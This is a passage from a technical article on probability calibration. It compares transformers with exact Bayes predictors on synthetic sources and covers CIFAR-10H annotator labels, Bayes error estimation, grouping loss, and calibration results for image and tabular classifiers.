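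The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. Suppose each sequence comes from a new coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the best prediction for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.67 after three heads in four tosses. Now suppose instead that each coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. After the same four tosses, 0.8 is 16 times as likely as 0.2, so the best prediction is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.76.

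These predictions are both true posteriors and finite-data Bayes predictions. The process draws a new coin for each sequence, so 0.76 is the true posterior given the four tosses. But the four tosses are also a small training set for this coin, and someone who knew its bias would predict 0.8 or 0.2. The predictions are calibrated over many coins but slow to become extreme. With the uniform prior, even if every toss lands tails, the predicted probability of heads does not fall below 0.01 until after the 99th toss.

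In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on each kind of coin. (A transformer is a network whose attention layers let each position use information from any earlier one.) They tested both transformers on the same sequences, which came from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the transformer trained on only those two biases had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower than the other (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The exact Bayes predictors for the two priors differed by 2.290 bits on the same sequences, so the transformers had learned from their training data how common each bias was.

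### Comparing entropies

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested several types of network on tasks where each sequence comes from a new source. In the matching task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After ten pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the ten that remain. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, so a network can't memorize them.

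The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. A header at the start of each sequence gives that Markov model's probabilities, so the network has to track the hidden state but doesn't have to infer the probabilities. In a third task, the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of a given symbol.

For the first two tasks, the main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the predicted distribution and that of the exact posterior:

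| Network | Matching, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba (a running memory with input-dependent updates) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM (an older type of running memory) | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM succeeded on the matching task, where it only had to remember which outputs had appeared, but failed the other two. The feedforward network received the whole sequence as one list and failed all three. In a fourth task, predicting a noisy linear function from six examples, the transformer had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact answer, and the feedforward network had 0.22 nats.

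Whether Mamba beats the transformer on the hidden Markov task depends on which transformer is used. The transformer in the table has an entropy error of 0.049 bits, but Agarwal and colleagues also report one with an error of only 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller. They describe the transformer in the table as a smaller model, although it has slightly more parameters (2.7 million against 2.68 million). Details of design and training evidently matter a great deal.

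Equal entropies also don't guarantee equal distributions. After ten pairs in the matching task, a network that spread its probability evenly over the ten outputs already used would have the right entropy, 3.32 bits, but would give the correct output zero probability. The paper acknowledges this and reports KL divergences averaging 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the matching task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov task.

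The second of these figures can't be quite right. The paper also reports an average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) of 0.018 for the hidden Markov task. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence must then be at least 2 × 0.018², or 0.00065 nats. Even if the paper left out the factor of one half, the minimum would be 0.00016. All these values are small, so the check still supports the claim that the distributions nearly match.

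### Comparing losses

Comparing log losses avoids the problem with entropy, because a transformer's average excess loss over the exact Bayes predictor is the KL divergence between their predictions, as long as the test sequences come from the training family.

Feder and Urbanke measured this gap on Markov chains with up to 64 symbols. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a chain with 64 symbols has 64 separate rows of probabilities. A short sequence reveals little about most of them. The sources therefore have some shared structure that lets a good predictor use what it has seen in one row to make predictions in another. The table gives the largest gap at any tested length and setting, in bits per token, taking the worse run where there were two:

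| Source | What the rows share | Two layers | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, known code | each token stands for a pair of symbols that change independently | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs, hidden code | the same, but the code changes with every sequence | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
| No common preference | only how uneven the rows are | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
| Common preference | some tokens are more likely after every token | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |

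The eight-layer models also saw four times as many training sequences as the two-layer ones, so depth alone may not explain their advantage.

One test measures predictions made when the current token has just appeared for the first time, so the sequence contains no example of what follows it. If the rows don't tend to favor the same tokens, the best prediction gives all 64 tokens equal probability. In one setting, after 64 tokens, a two-layer transformer's loss was only 0.0004 bits above the loss of this uniform prediction. A predictor that counts how often each token has appeared had a loss 0.337 bits above it, because chance differences in frequency changed its probabilities. When the rows did tend to favor the same tokens, an eight-layer transformer used this pattern, and its loss was 0.793 bits below that of a uniform prediction, compared with 0.799 bits below for the exact Bayes predictor.

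The transformers fell short mainly where they had to discover hidden structure with few layers. The hidden-code task has about 259 million essentially different codes. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayes predictor's loss was 0.038 bits above the loss of a predictor that knew the source's probabilities. The two-layer models were 0.143 and 0.134 bits above that baseline, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs (0.124). The eight-layer models reached 0.040. These gaps don't show how much of the two-layer models' excess loss was miscalibration and how much was grouping loss.

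Sequences of intermediate length were also difficult. In the hidden-code task, the eight-layer models' gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens but only about 0.002 bits after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the correct prediction is hardest to imitate when the evidence has ruled out some codes but many remain possible.

### Inputs longer than those in training

A transformer can match the posterior at the sequence length it was trained on but become less accurate on longer inputs. Agarwal and colleagues trained their best transformer for the hidden Markov task on sequences of 20 steps. Its entropy error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. A version without attention in the last two layers had a still small error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but 1.79 bits at 50.

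*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains one way transformers can fail on longer inputs. Its transformers receive a list of counts, each from a Poisson distribution with its own unknown rate, and estimate all the rates. Each estimate uses the whole list, because the counts together show how the rates are distributed. This approach is called empirical Bayes.

These transformers have no information about position, and attention takes weighted averages over the list, so the output depends on the proportions of different values but not on how many values there are. A transformer trained on lists of length n therefore treats a longer list of length m as if each observation had only n/m of its normal weight, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power n/m before applying Bayes' rule. Cannella and colleagues compared trained transformers with Bayesian estimators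 that used various powers and found the closest match near n/m. The error stayed low on longer lists but eventually stopped improving.

A predictor that had learned the uniform-prior rule for ten coin tosses, and then saw 800 heads in 1,000, would treat them as eight in ten and predict heads with probability 0.75 instead of 0.80. If all 1,000 tosses were tails, it would still give heads a probability of 1/12. This would be real underconfidence, because the input contains the evidence for a more extreme prediction. However, Cannella and colleagues studied estimates of rates under squared error. Language models receive information about position and train on contexts of many lengths, so they may not show the same effect.

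### How small errors add up

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the KL divergence for whole sequences is the sum of the average divergences at each position. A gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, so the model's probability for a typical sequence is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

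In the hidden-code task, the two-layer transformers' total gap over 1,024 predictions was 105 to 108 bits, and the eight-layer transformers' was 8 to 10. The gap at the last position poorly predicts the total. If the first eight-layer model had kept its final gap of 0.0024 bits throughout, its total would have been only 2.5 bits, so most of its actual total came from larger gaps at earlier positions.

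This accumulation does not make the individual predictions worse. A model can have nearly perfect next-token probabilities and still be far off on the probability of a long text, or generate long texts that the source never would. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.001 at each step to tokens that are impossible at that point, and is otherwise exact. The KL divergence is just 0.0014 bits per token, but 63% of the 1,000-token texts it generates will contain at least one impossible token.

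### Rare sequences

Most long sentences are individually very rare, but together they make up much of a language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested how well models estimate the probabilities of such sentences. They first trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and used it to generate the data, since it gives an exact probability for every sentence it can generate. They then trained new models on a million of the generated sentences and compared the new models' probabilities with the first model's on 500,000 others.

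The new models gave most of the test sentences too low a probability, and the error was largest for the rarest. The models did not overestimate the probability of the most common sentences. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. The models overestimated the probability of the damaged sentences. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences.

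Some of the underestimation is unavoidable. For sentences drawn from the source, the average of log(model probability / true probability) is minus the KL divergence, so this average is negative for every imperfect model, including overconfident ones. The link between underestimation and rarity is more informative, though part of it may reflect length, because longer sentences tend to be rarer and can accumulate more error.

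The overestimated probabilities of damaged sentences are better evidence that the models spread probability too widely, but they don't establish underconfidence. The finite-data Bayes predictor would also assign some probability to sentences that the source might produce, even if the source turned out to almost never produce them.

When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, more data reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. One of these models had the same architecture as the source and could in principle have matched it exactly, so the remaining error must come from the training procedure or from a need for far more data.

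Later comparisons with known sources mostly use averages. Both *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) and *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) measure the KL divergence between a trained model and an artificial source, which captures the total error but doesn't show how it divides between common and rare strings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about estimating how often a given model produces a rare output. Such outputs matter because one with a probability of one in a million will appear about a thousand times in a billion uses. But even a perfect estimate of the model's probability would not show whether it matches the source's probability.

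### From artificial sources to language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can bring a transformer within a few thousandths of a bit of the exact posterior, even when the prediction requires combining evidence from a whole sequence. So neither the architecture nor the loss function rules out a close match in a large language model.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that a network that fails on such tasks cannot make Bayesian predictions in natural language. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since two transformers of almost the same size differed by a factor of 650 on one task. Feder and Urbanke also cite experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues in which LSTMs and transformers reached the same loss on another kind of random source. A failure may therefore reflect a particular training run more than what the architecture can do.

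Success on these tasks is also hard to extrapolate to models trained on web text. Feder and Urbanke's largest models had 26 million parameters and at most 64 symbols, and every training sequence was a fresh draw from a fixed family. Web text repeats itself, changes over time and does not come from a family that anyone can write down. LeBrun and colleagues used a source closer to real text and found substantial errors, but their models were small by current standards, and they suspect that their artificial language has less structure than a natural one.

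The biggest difference may be that a language model often receives text unlike its training data. Even exact Bayesian prediction can then be badly miscalibrated. For example, a Bayesian predictor whose prior allows only coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8 will settle near 0.2 if the true bias is 0.4, however many tosses it is given. After 256 tosses of such a coin, its loss was 0.151 bits per toss above the minimum, and the loss of the transformer trained on those two biases was 0.130 above it. In another test, Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled the tokens of the known-code source. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of the exact predictor for the original code was still 2.30 bits per token above the minimum, and the transformer's was 2.31 above it.

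One consequence of Bayesian prediction can be tested without knowing the posterior. If the order of the observations carries no information, the current prediction must equal the average of the possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. For example, after three heads in four tosses, the uniform-prior prediction is 2/3. The next toss will change it to 5/7 with probability 2/3 or to 4/7 with probability 1/3, which average to 2/3. Feder and Urbanke cite Falck, Wang and Holmes, who found violations of this condition in large language models. Passing the test does not show that a model's predictions match the posterior, because a model that always predicted 0.5 would also pass.

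## Substitutes for the true posterior on real data

Real data usually have one label per input, which reveals almost nothing about that input's true posterior. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.7 probability of having a disease, and 700 of them have it. Every patient's true posterior could be 0.7, or it could be 1 for the 700 and 0 for the other 300, because some complicated combination of their measurements determines who has the disease. If that combination is too irregular for anyone to find, the labels look the same in both cases. But the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true posterior is 0 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite proofs that estimating the posterior for individual inputs is impossible in general, so any substitute needs more labels, further assumptions or a more modest goal.

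A second label per input would help a great deal. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws from the true posterior for the same input, then

E[(S − Y₁)(S − Y₂)] = E[(S − Q)²]

because each label averages Q once the input is fixed. For the 1,000 patients, the average product would be 0 if every posterior were 0.7. It would be 0.21 if the posteriors were all 0 or 1, because the two labels would then always agree. Two labels per input therefore reveal the average distance from the posterior, although they still don't reveal the posterior of any particular patient.

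It is hard to draw a second label for the same input. Retesting a patient doesn't rerun the process that determined whether they have the disease. Researchers can ask more people what an image shows, but their answers may not come from the process that produced the original labels.

### Fifty opinions per image

The best-known collection of repeated labels is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked people online to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Each person sorted 200 images into the ten classes. After excluding 14 people who failed attention checks, the team had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

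They argue that the share of people who choose each class estimates the true posterior better than a single label, which gives every other class probability zero. To test whether the shares are useful, they trained eight types of network on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with the original labels and once with the shares. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training on the shares raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered the log loss from 0.7 to 0.5. The gains were larger on less familiar images. For example, when the networks had to classify a zebra as a horse or an ibex as a deer, the log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on the shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

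So the shares contain information that single labels lack, but this doesn't make them the true posterior. A network trained on 9,000 images with single labels is likely to be overconfident, and most softer targets would reduce its log loss.

A further experiment is more informative about what the shares measure. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained them further, either on the original labels of the test images or on the annotators' shares. They then measured the log loss on held-out images against both kinds of label:

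| Network | Further training | Log loss against annotators | Log loss against original labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | none | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| VGG | original labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| VGG | annotators' shares | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet | none | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet | original labels | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| DenseNet | annotators' shares | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| PyramidNet | none | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| PyramidNet | original labels | 0.51 | 0.11 |
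| PyramidNet | annotators' shares | 0.28 | 0.13 |

CIFAR-10 classifiers don't learn to predict the share of annotators who chose each class. In the last two columns, the loss against the annotators is between 1.6 and 4.6 times the loss against the original labels. If the original labels were draws from the annotators' distribution, the two losses would be nearly equal, because the expected log loss is the same whether we average over one draw per image or over fifty. With 10,000 images, chance can't explain gaps of this size. Training on the shares also made the networks slightly worse at predicting the original labels than further training on those labels did.

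### Where the disagreement comes from

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that CIFAR-10's creators found images by typing class names into search engines, shrank them, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. If a fifth of them mistake a blurred cat for a dog, but nearly every image like it came from a search for cats, the true posterior for "cat" is close to 1. A network that predicts 0.99 would then be close to the true posterior, even though it would look overconfident compared with the annotators' 0.80.

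Carelessness adds to the disagreement. The attention checks used obvious images, and people stayed in the dataset if they got at least 75% of them right. If one click in fifty is a slip, expected agreement can't exceed about 98%, however clear the image.

Random variation matters too, especially for extreme probabilities. The share can exceed 0.99 only if all 51 annotators agree. But if 98% of all possible annotators would agree on an image, all 51 will still agree 36% of the time. At 95% confidence, 51 unanimous answers are compatible with a long-run share as low as 0.94, and it would take about 300 to establish that the share is above 0.99. Chance also widens the histogram of shares, so one can't compare it directly with a histogram of predictions. CIFAR-10H is therefore of little use for judging whether a network makes too few extreme predictions.

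Comparing a network's probabilities with annotators' vote shares is more useful in the middle of the range. If half the annotators choose "deer" and half choose "horse", a network that gives "horse" 0.99 clearly disagrees with them. Whether the network is wrong depends on the task. If it is meant to predict the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, the true posterior is by definition the long-run share of annotators who choose each answer. This is a natural goal for subjective questions, such as whether a comment is rude. For a classifier trained on labels from another source, the comparison is valid only if annotators disagree as often as that source would.

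### The lowest achievable error

A more modest goal is to estimate one number, the lowest achievable error rate or Bayes error, instead of the posterior for every input. One can do this with soft labels, which are probabilities attached to cases in place of class names. (The estimates from normalizing flows needed a generative model of the images.) With two classes, it is the average probability of the less likely one:

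Bayes error = E[min(Q, 1 − Q)]

Ishida and colleagues average this minimum over the soft labels. Suppose five cases have true posteriors of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.02. The minimums are 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02, and their average is 0.154, so the best classifier would get about 15% of such cases wrong. The calculation needs neither a trained model nor the inputs themselves, which helps when, for example, a hospital can't share its patient records. With 10,000 exact posteriors, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability.

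In practice, soft labels are the shares of a limited number of annotators who chose each class, which biases the Bayes error estimate downward. Suppose the true posterior is 0.5 and three people label the case. They all agree a quarter of the time, which makes the smaller class share 0, and otherwise split two to one, which makes it 1/3. The average is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With 50 people it is 0.44, and with one person it is always 0. Ishida and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if the more likely class in each case is also known, but it usually isn't.

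Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, show that the bias is usually much smaller than the earlier theory allowed. For a case with posterior q and m annotators, it is at most

q(1 − q) / (m × |2q − 1|)

or the square root of π/(2m), whichever is smaller. With 50 annotators, this limit is 0.002 at a posterior of 0.9 and 0.18 at 0.5. Clear cases therefore contribute almost no bias, and most benchmark images are clear.

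For CIFAR-10 divided into animals and other objects, Ushio and colleagues calculate that the bias can't exceed 0.0028, whereas the earlier formula gave a bound of 0.557. But their calculation requires an upper limit on the Bayes error, and they use a vision transformer's 0.05% error on the original labels. The Bayes error for the annotators' labels may well be higher. With a limit of 1%, the same formula gives a bound of 0.014, which is larger than the quantity being estimated.

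### A classifier that beats the best possible classifier

The CIFAR-10H estimates had a more serious problem. Ishida and colleagues grouped the ten classes into two in four ways, and each time the vision transformer's error on the original labels was below the estimated minimum. They first suspected that the network had benefited from test images resembling its training images. Removing near-duplicates and switching to a newly collected test set raised its error, but not above the estimate.

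The shrunken images are again the more likely explanation, because they made the annotators less certain than the original labelling process. When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from the annotators' shares, the transformer's error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. So the transformer nearly always picked the class that most annotators preferred, though this result does not measure the accuracy of its probabilities.

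They collected their own annotations for Fashion-MNIST. The estimated Bayes error for telling five kinds of clothing, such as shirts and dresses, from the other five was 3.48%. A ResNet-18 had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the annotators, so it may have been close to the lowest possible error for those labels.

### Why calibrating the soft labels may not be enough

If annotators are too uncertain, recalibrating their shares against the original labels may not be enough. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone can't repair "corrupted" soft labels, meaning those that come from the wrong process. In their example, two equally common classes never overlap, so the Bayes error is 0. A calibration method that assigns 0.5 to every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5.

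The cause is the same averaging that produces grouping loss. A calibrated soft label C is the average of the true posteriors in its group, and the function min(q, 1 − q) peaks in the middle, so

min(C, 1 − C) ≥ average of min(Q, 1 − Q) within the group

Calibrated soft labels therefore give an upper limit on the Bayes error, apart from sampling error. The limit equals the Bayes error only if no group contains posteriors on both sides of one half. Overconfident soft labels instead give estimates that are too low. When Ishida and colleagues put a network's own predictions into the formula on simulated data, the estimate was too low in three of four experiments, which they attribute to overconfidence. A network's own predictions therefore can't be used to reliably estimate how much it could improve.

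Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration, which keeps the order of the soft labels but changes their values. It finds the non-decreasing sequence that fits the recorded labels with the least squared error. For example, suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of annotators say that four images, respectively, show animals, and the recorded labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two labels decrease from 1 to 0, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

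They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the Bayes error as cases are added, provided the corruption preserves the order of the true posteriors. This condition is much weaker than requiring the soft labels to be correct. The bound on the estimate's error shrinks slowly, by about half for every eightfold increase in data. Random noise, such as that from having few annotators, adds an error that more cases don't remove.

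Nobody can check the order without knowing the posteriors, and it could easily be wrong. If most annotators mistake a camouflaged frog for a rock on a truck bed, a smaller share of them may choose "animal" for the frog than for a blurred car, even though the frog's true posterior is close to 1. Isotonic calibration would then average cases with very different posteriors, and the estimate would be too high.

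On simulated data with known posteriors, soft labels that were too uncertain gave an estimate of the Bayes error that was far too high, and calibration largely corrected it. Without calibration, collecting more labels per case made the estimate worse, because the downward bias from chance with few labels had partly cancelled the upward bias from excessive uncertainty. The choice of calibration method also mattered. In one set of simulations, beta calibration, a three-parameter method, did badly even though its formula could reverse the corruption exactly.

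For real data, Ushio and colleagues use a test called FeeBee. It replaces a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones, which changes the Bayes error of a two-class problem in a known way:

new Bayes error = ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) × old Bayes error

If the error is 1% before noise is added and ρ is 0.2, it is 10.8% afterward. A good estimator should follow these changes. The test penalizes only estimates outside a range based on the best known classifier's error, so an estimator can be wrong without penalty if it stays inside that range. The test is strict for CIFAR-10, where the range before noise is added is only 0 to 0.05%. It is much looser for the peer reviews of 32,829 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. No classifier was available for that dataset, so the range is based on the error of a reviewer who rejects every paper. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling were among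 the best methods on most datasets.

The peer-review data also show that the meaning of the estimate depends on the input. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' average scores into acceptance probabilities and estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% to 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This error is how often the best guess based on the average score would differ from the final decision. Ushio and colleagues describe it as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. But neither the scores nor the decisions establish which papers are good, so the data can't support that reading.

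Even an exact Bayes error is of limited use for judging predicted probabilities. Comparing a classifier's error rate with it can show that the classifier makes more mistakes than necessary, and an error rate below the estimated Bayes error suggests a problem with the soft labels or the test set. The comparison can't detect underconfidence, because underconfidence can leave every decision unchanged.

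### Comparing regions with the same prediction

Perez-Lebel and colleagues compare groups of inputs, so they need only one label per input. For example, some feature of the input might divide all the cases that a model predicts at about 0.7 into two equal regions. If 60% of cases in one region are positive and 80% in the other, the true posteriors can't all be 0.7. The variance between the regions is 0.1² = 0.01, so the grouping loss at that prediction, in squared error, is at least 0.01. It may be larger, because the posteriors can also vary within each region.

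The lower bound holds for any division into regions, but a poor division makes it weak. To find a good one, Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 bins and use half of the data to fit a decision tree within each bin, splitting on features that separate positive from negative cases. They then measure the outcome rates in the tree's regions on the other half, so that chance patterns in the cases used for fitting don't inflate the bound.

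Two corrections keep the bound from being too high. The first subtracts an estimate of chance variation, since the observed rates in small regions differ by chance even if all the posteriors are equal. With 30 cases and a true rate of one half, this adds about 0.008 to the variance, which is as large as many of the reported effects. With 100 cases in each of the two regions above, the correction lowers the bound from 0.0100 to 0.0090. The second correction accounts for the bins, which combine slightly different predictions and so create some variation that isn't due to model error. On simulated data with a known posterior, the corrected bound came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected figure was much too high.

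### Familiar and unfamiliar images

They applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. There were too few images per class to study each class, so they tested only the probability that the network's top choice is correct. The test sets were ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with heavy artificial snow, and ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 drawings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. All losses in the table are squared errors:

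| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Grouping loss, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt Large | ordinary | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| ConvNeXt Large | renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 |
| ViT L-16 | ordinary | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| ViT L-16 | snow | 40.9% | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| ViT L-16 | renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 |
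| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 69.8% | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-18 | snow | 10.5% | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-18 | renditions | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 |

The method found little or no grouping loss in any network on ordinary photographs, but a substantial amount in many of them on unfamiliar images. ConvNeXt Large was almost perfectly calibrated on the snowy photographs, with a miscalibration of 0.002, but its grouping loss was at least 15 times as large, so a reliability diagram would have missed most of the problem.

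Recalibrating the networks on the unfamiliar images removed nearly all the miscalibration but left the grouping loss about the same. For ConvNeXt Large on the renditions, the lower bound on the grouping loss was 0.060 after recalibration, so a typical prediction was still off by at least 0.24. The regions seemed to reflect an image's realism or the kind of rendition. The networks were underconfident on some kinds, such as sketches, and overconfident on others, such as embroidery and tattoos, and these errors cancelled in the average.

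Calibration and grouping loss could also rank networks differently. On the renditions, a small ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 29% and a smaller vision transformer, ViT B-16, had 30%. The ConvNeXt was better calibrated (0.017 against 0.044), but the bound on its grouping loss was higher (0.036 against 0.019).

The pattern was the same for text. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested BART, a language model that other developers had trained to judge whether a question belongs to a stated topic. The bound was 0.000 on the five topics from its training and 0.015 on five new topics.

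A bound near zero on familiar data doesn't show that networks match the true posterior there. The trees divide images by the features in the network's next-to-last layer, so they can only find distinctions that the network still represents but doesn't use in its prediction. Training pushes the last layer to use those features well on familiar data, so we should expect a bound near zero. If an earlier layer has discarded useful information, two images with different posteriors may have identical features, and no division of those features can separate them.

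### Calibrated, accurate and wrong almost everywhere

Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that makes this limitation concrete. It is a more realistic relative of their earlier example, which output only 0.2 and 0.7. The prediction S is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, as in the last layer of an ordinary network. They then define the true posterior as

Q = S + ψ × min(S, 1 − S, |1/2 − S|)

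where ψ is a number between −1 and 1. It depends on a direction in the feature space that the weighted sum ignores, and positive and negative values are equally common and cancel out. The average posterior among cases with the same prediction is therefore S, so the classifier is calibrated. The minimum in the formula keeps Q between 0 and 1 and on the same side of one half as S, so no other classifier can be more accurate. Yet the prediction is wrong wherever ψ isn't zero, which can be almost everywhere.

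Suppose ψ is always −1 or 1. Then half of the cases predicted at 0.8 have a true posterior of 0.6, and the other half have a true posterior of 1. Likewise, at every prediction from 0.75 upwards, half of the cases are certain to be positive. If the model's predictions all lay between 0.1 and 0.9, none would be extreme, while many of the true posteriors would be exactly 0 or 1. The model would then have a severe shortage of extreme predictions without being underconfident.

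The lowest achievable error would not reveal the problem. The formula gives an error of 0.2 for a prediction of 0.8, and the true posteriors of 0.6 and 1 give errors of 0.4 and 0, which also average 0.2. Dividing the cases into regions would reveal it if the tree split them along the ignored direction. The outcome rates in the two regions would then be 60% and 100%, and the bound would equal the full grouping loss of 0.04. But if an earlier layer had already removed that direction from the features, the bound would be zero, even for a model with exactly the same predictions and errors.

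## Calibration of models on real outcomes

Real data with one label per case can show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but not how far its probabilities are from the true posterior. Results have varied with the kind of model, the year and the training method.

### Image classifiers since 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that the deeper networks of 2017 were typically not well calibrated. Before any correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 0.04 and 0.10 on both text and images. It rose when they made a network deeper or wider, and when they added batch normalization, even though accuracy slightly improved. They did not claim to have found the cause, but later papers repeated the suggestion that larger and more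 accurate networks are less well calibrated.

Two of their datasets, house numbers and Reuters news stories, gave ECEs below 0.01. The models also had their lowest error rates on these datasets, about 2% and 3%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE for the top class can't exceed its error rate, because its average confidence can't exceed 1. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration.

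*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models and found that the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, contrary to the supposed trend. On ImageNet, two of its vision transformers had ECEs of 0.010 and 0.017, with error rates of 19.4% and 11.8%, while Guo and colleagues' two networks had ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063. Within a family, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. The amount of pretraining didn't explain the newer families' better calibration. A ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million images and one pretrained on 300 million both had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main cause.

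The size of these differences depends partly on how calibration is measured. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model with a 19.4% error rate could have an ECE of up to about 0.016 by chance, so the smaller transformer's ECE of 0.010 may be entirely due to chance. They also found that, after temperature scaling, more accurate ResNets looked either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins.

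Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the more recent image models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably about 77%. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 0.016. It also lowered the ECE of a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy from 0.038 to 0.021.

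Hekler and colleagues present this as a contradiction of the 2021 results, but one of the model families in those results, Minderer and colleagues' EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was already strongly underconfident. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing. Newer training methods rely heavily on this kind of regularization, which is a likely reason for the underconfidence. The vision transformers in the two studies also had quite different ECEs, which suggests that training matters at least as much as architecture. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks of every generation were better calibrated than transformers, so a ranking from ImageNet may not hold for biomedical images.

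### Twenty-one classifiers on tables

Much real prediction uses tables of measurements instead of images. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 classifiers on two-class tabular tasks. TabICL, a pretrained network, had the best average rank for log loss (2.5), followed by CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On a measure of calibration alone, the best average rank went to the naive classifier from calibration theory, which ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies.

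They also tested five ways of recalibrating the models on held-out cases. Venn–Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression slightly raised it, and a method called Pearsonify raised it markedly. Isotonic regression probably did poorly partly because it can output exactly 0 or 1, and a single mistake at such a prediction makes the log loss infinite unless the software imposes a limit. Venn–Abers prediction also uses isotonic regression, but fits it twice, once assuming the new case is positive and once assuming it is negative, and the combined probability is never exactly 0 or 1.

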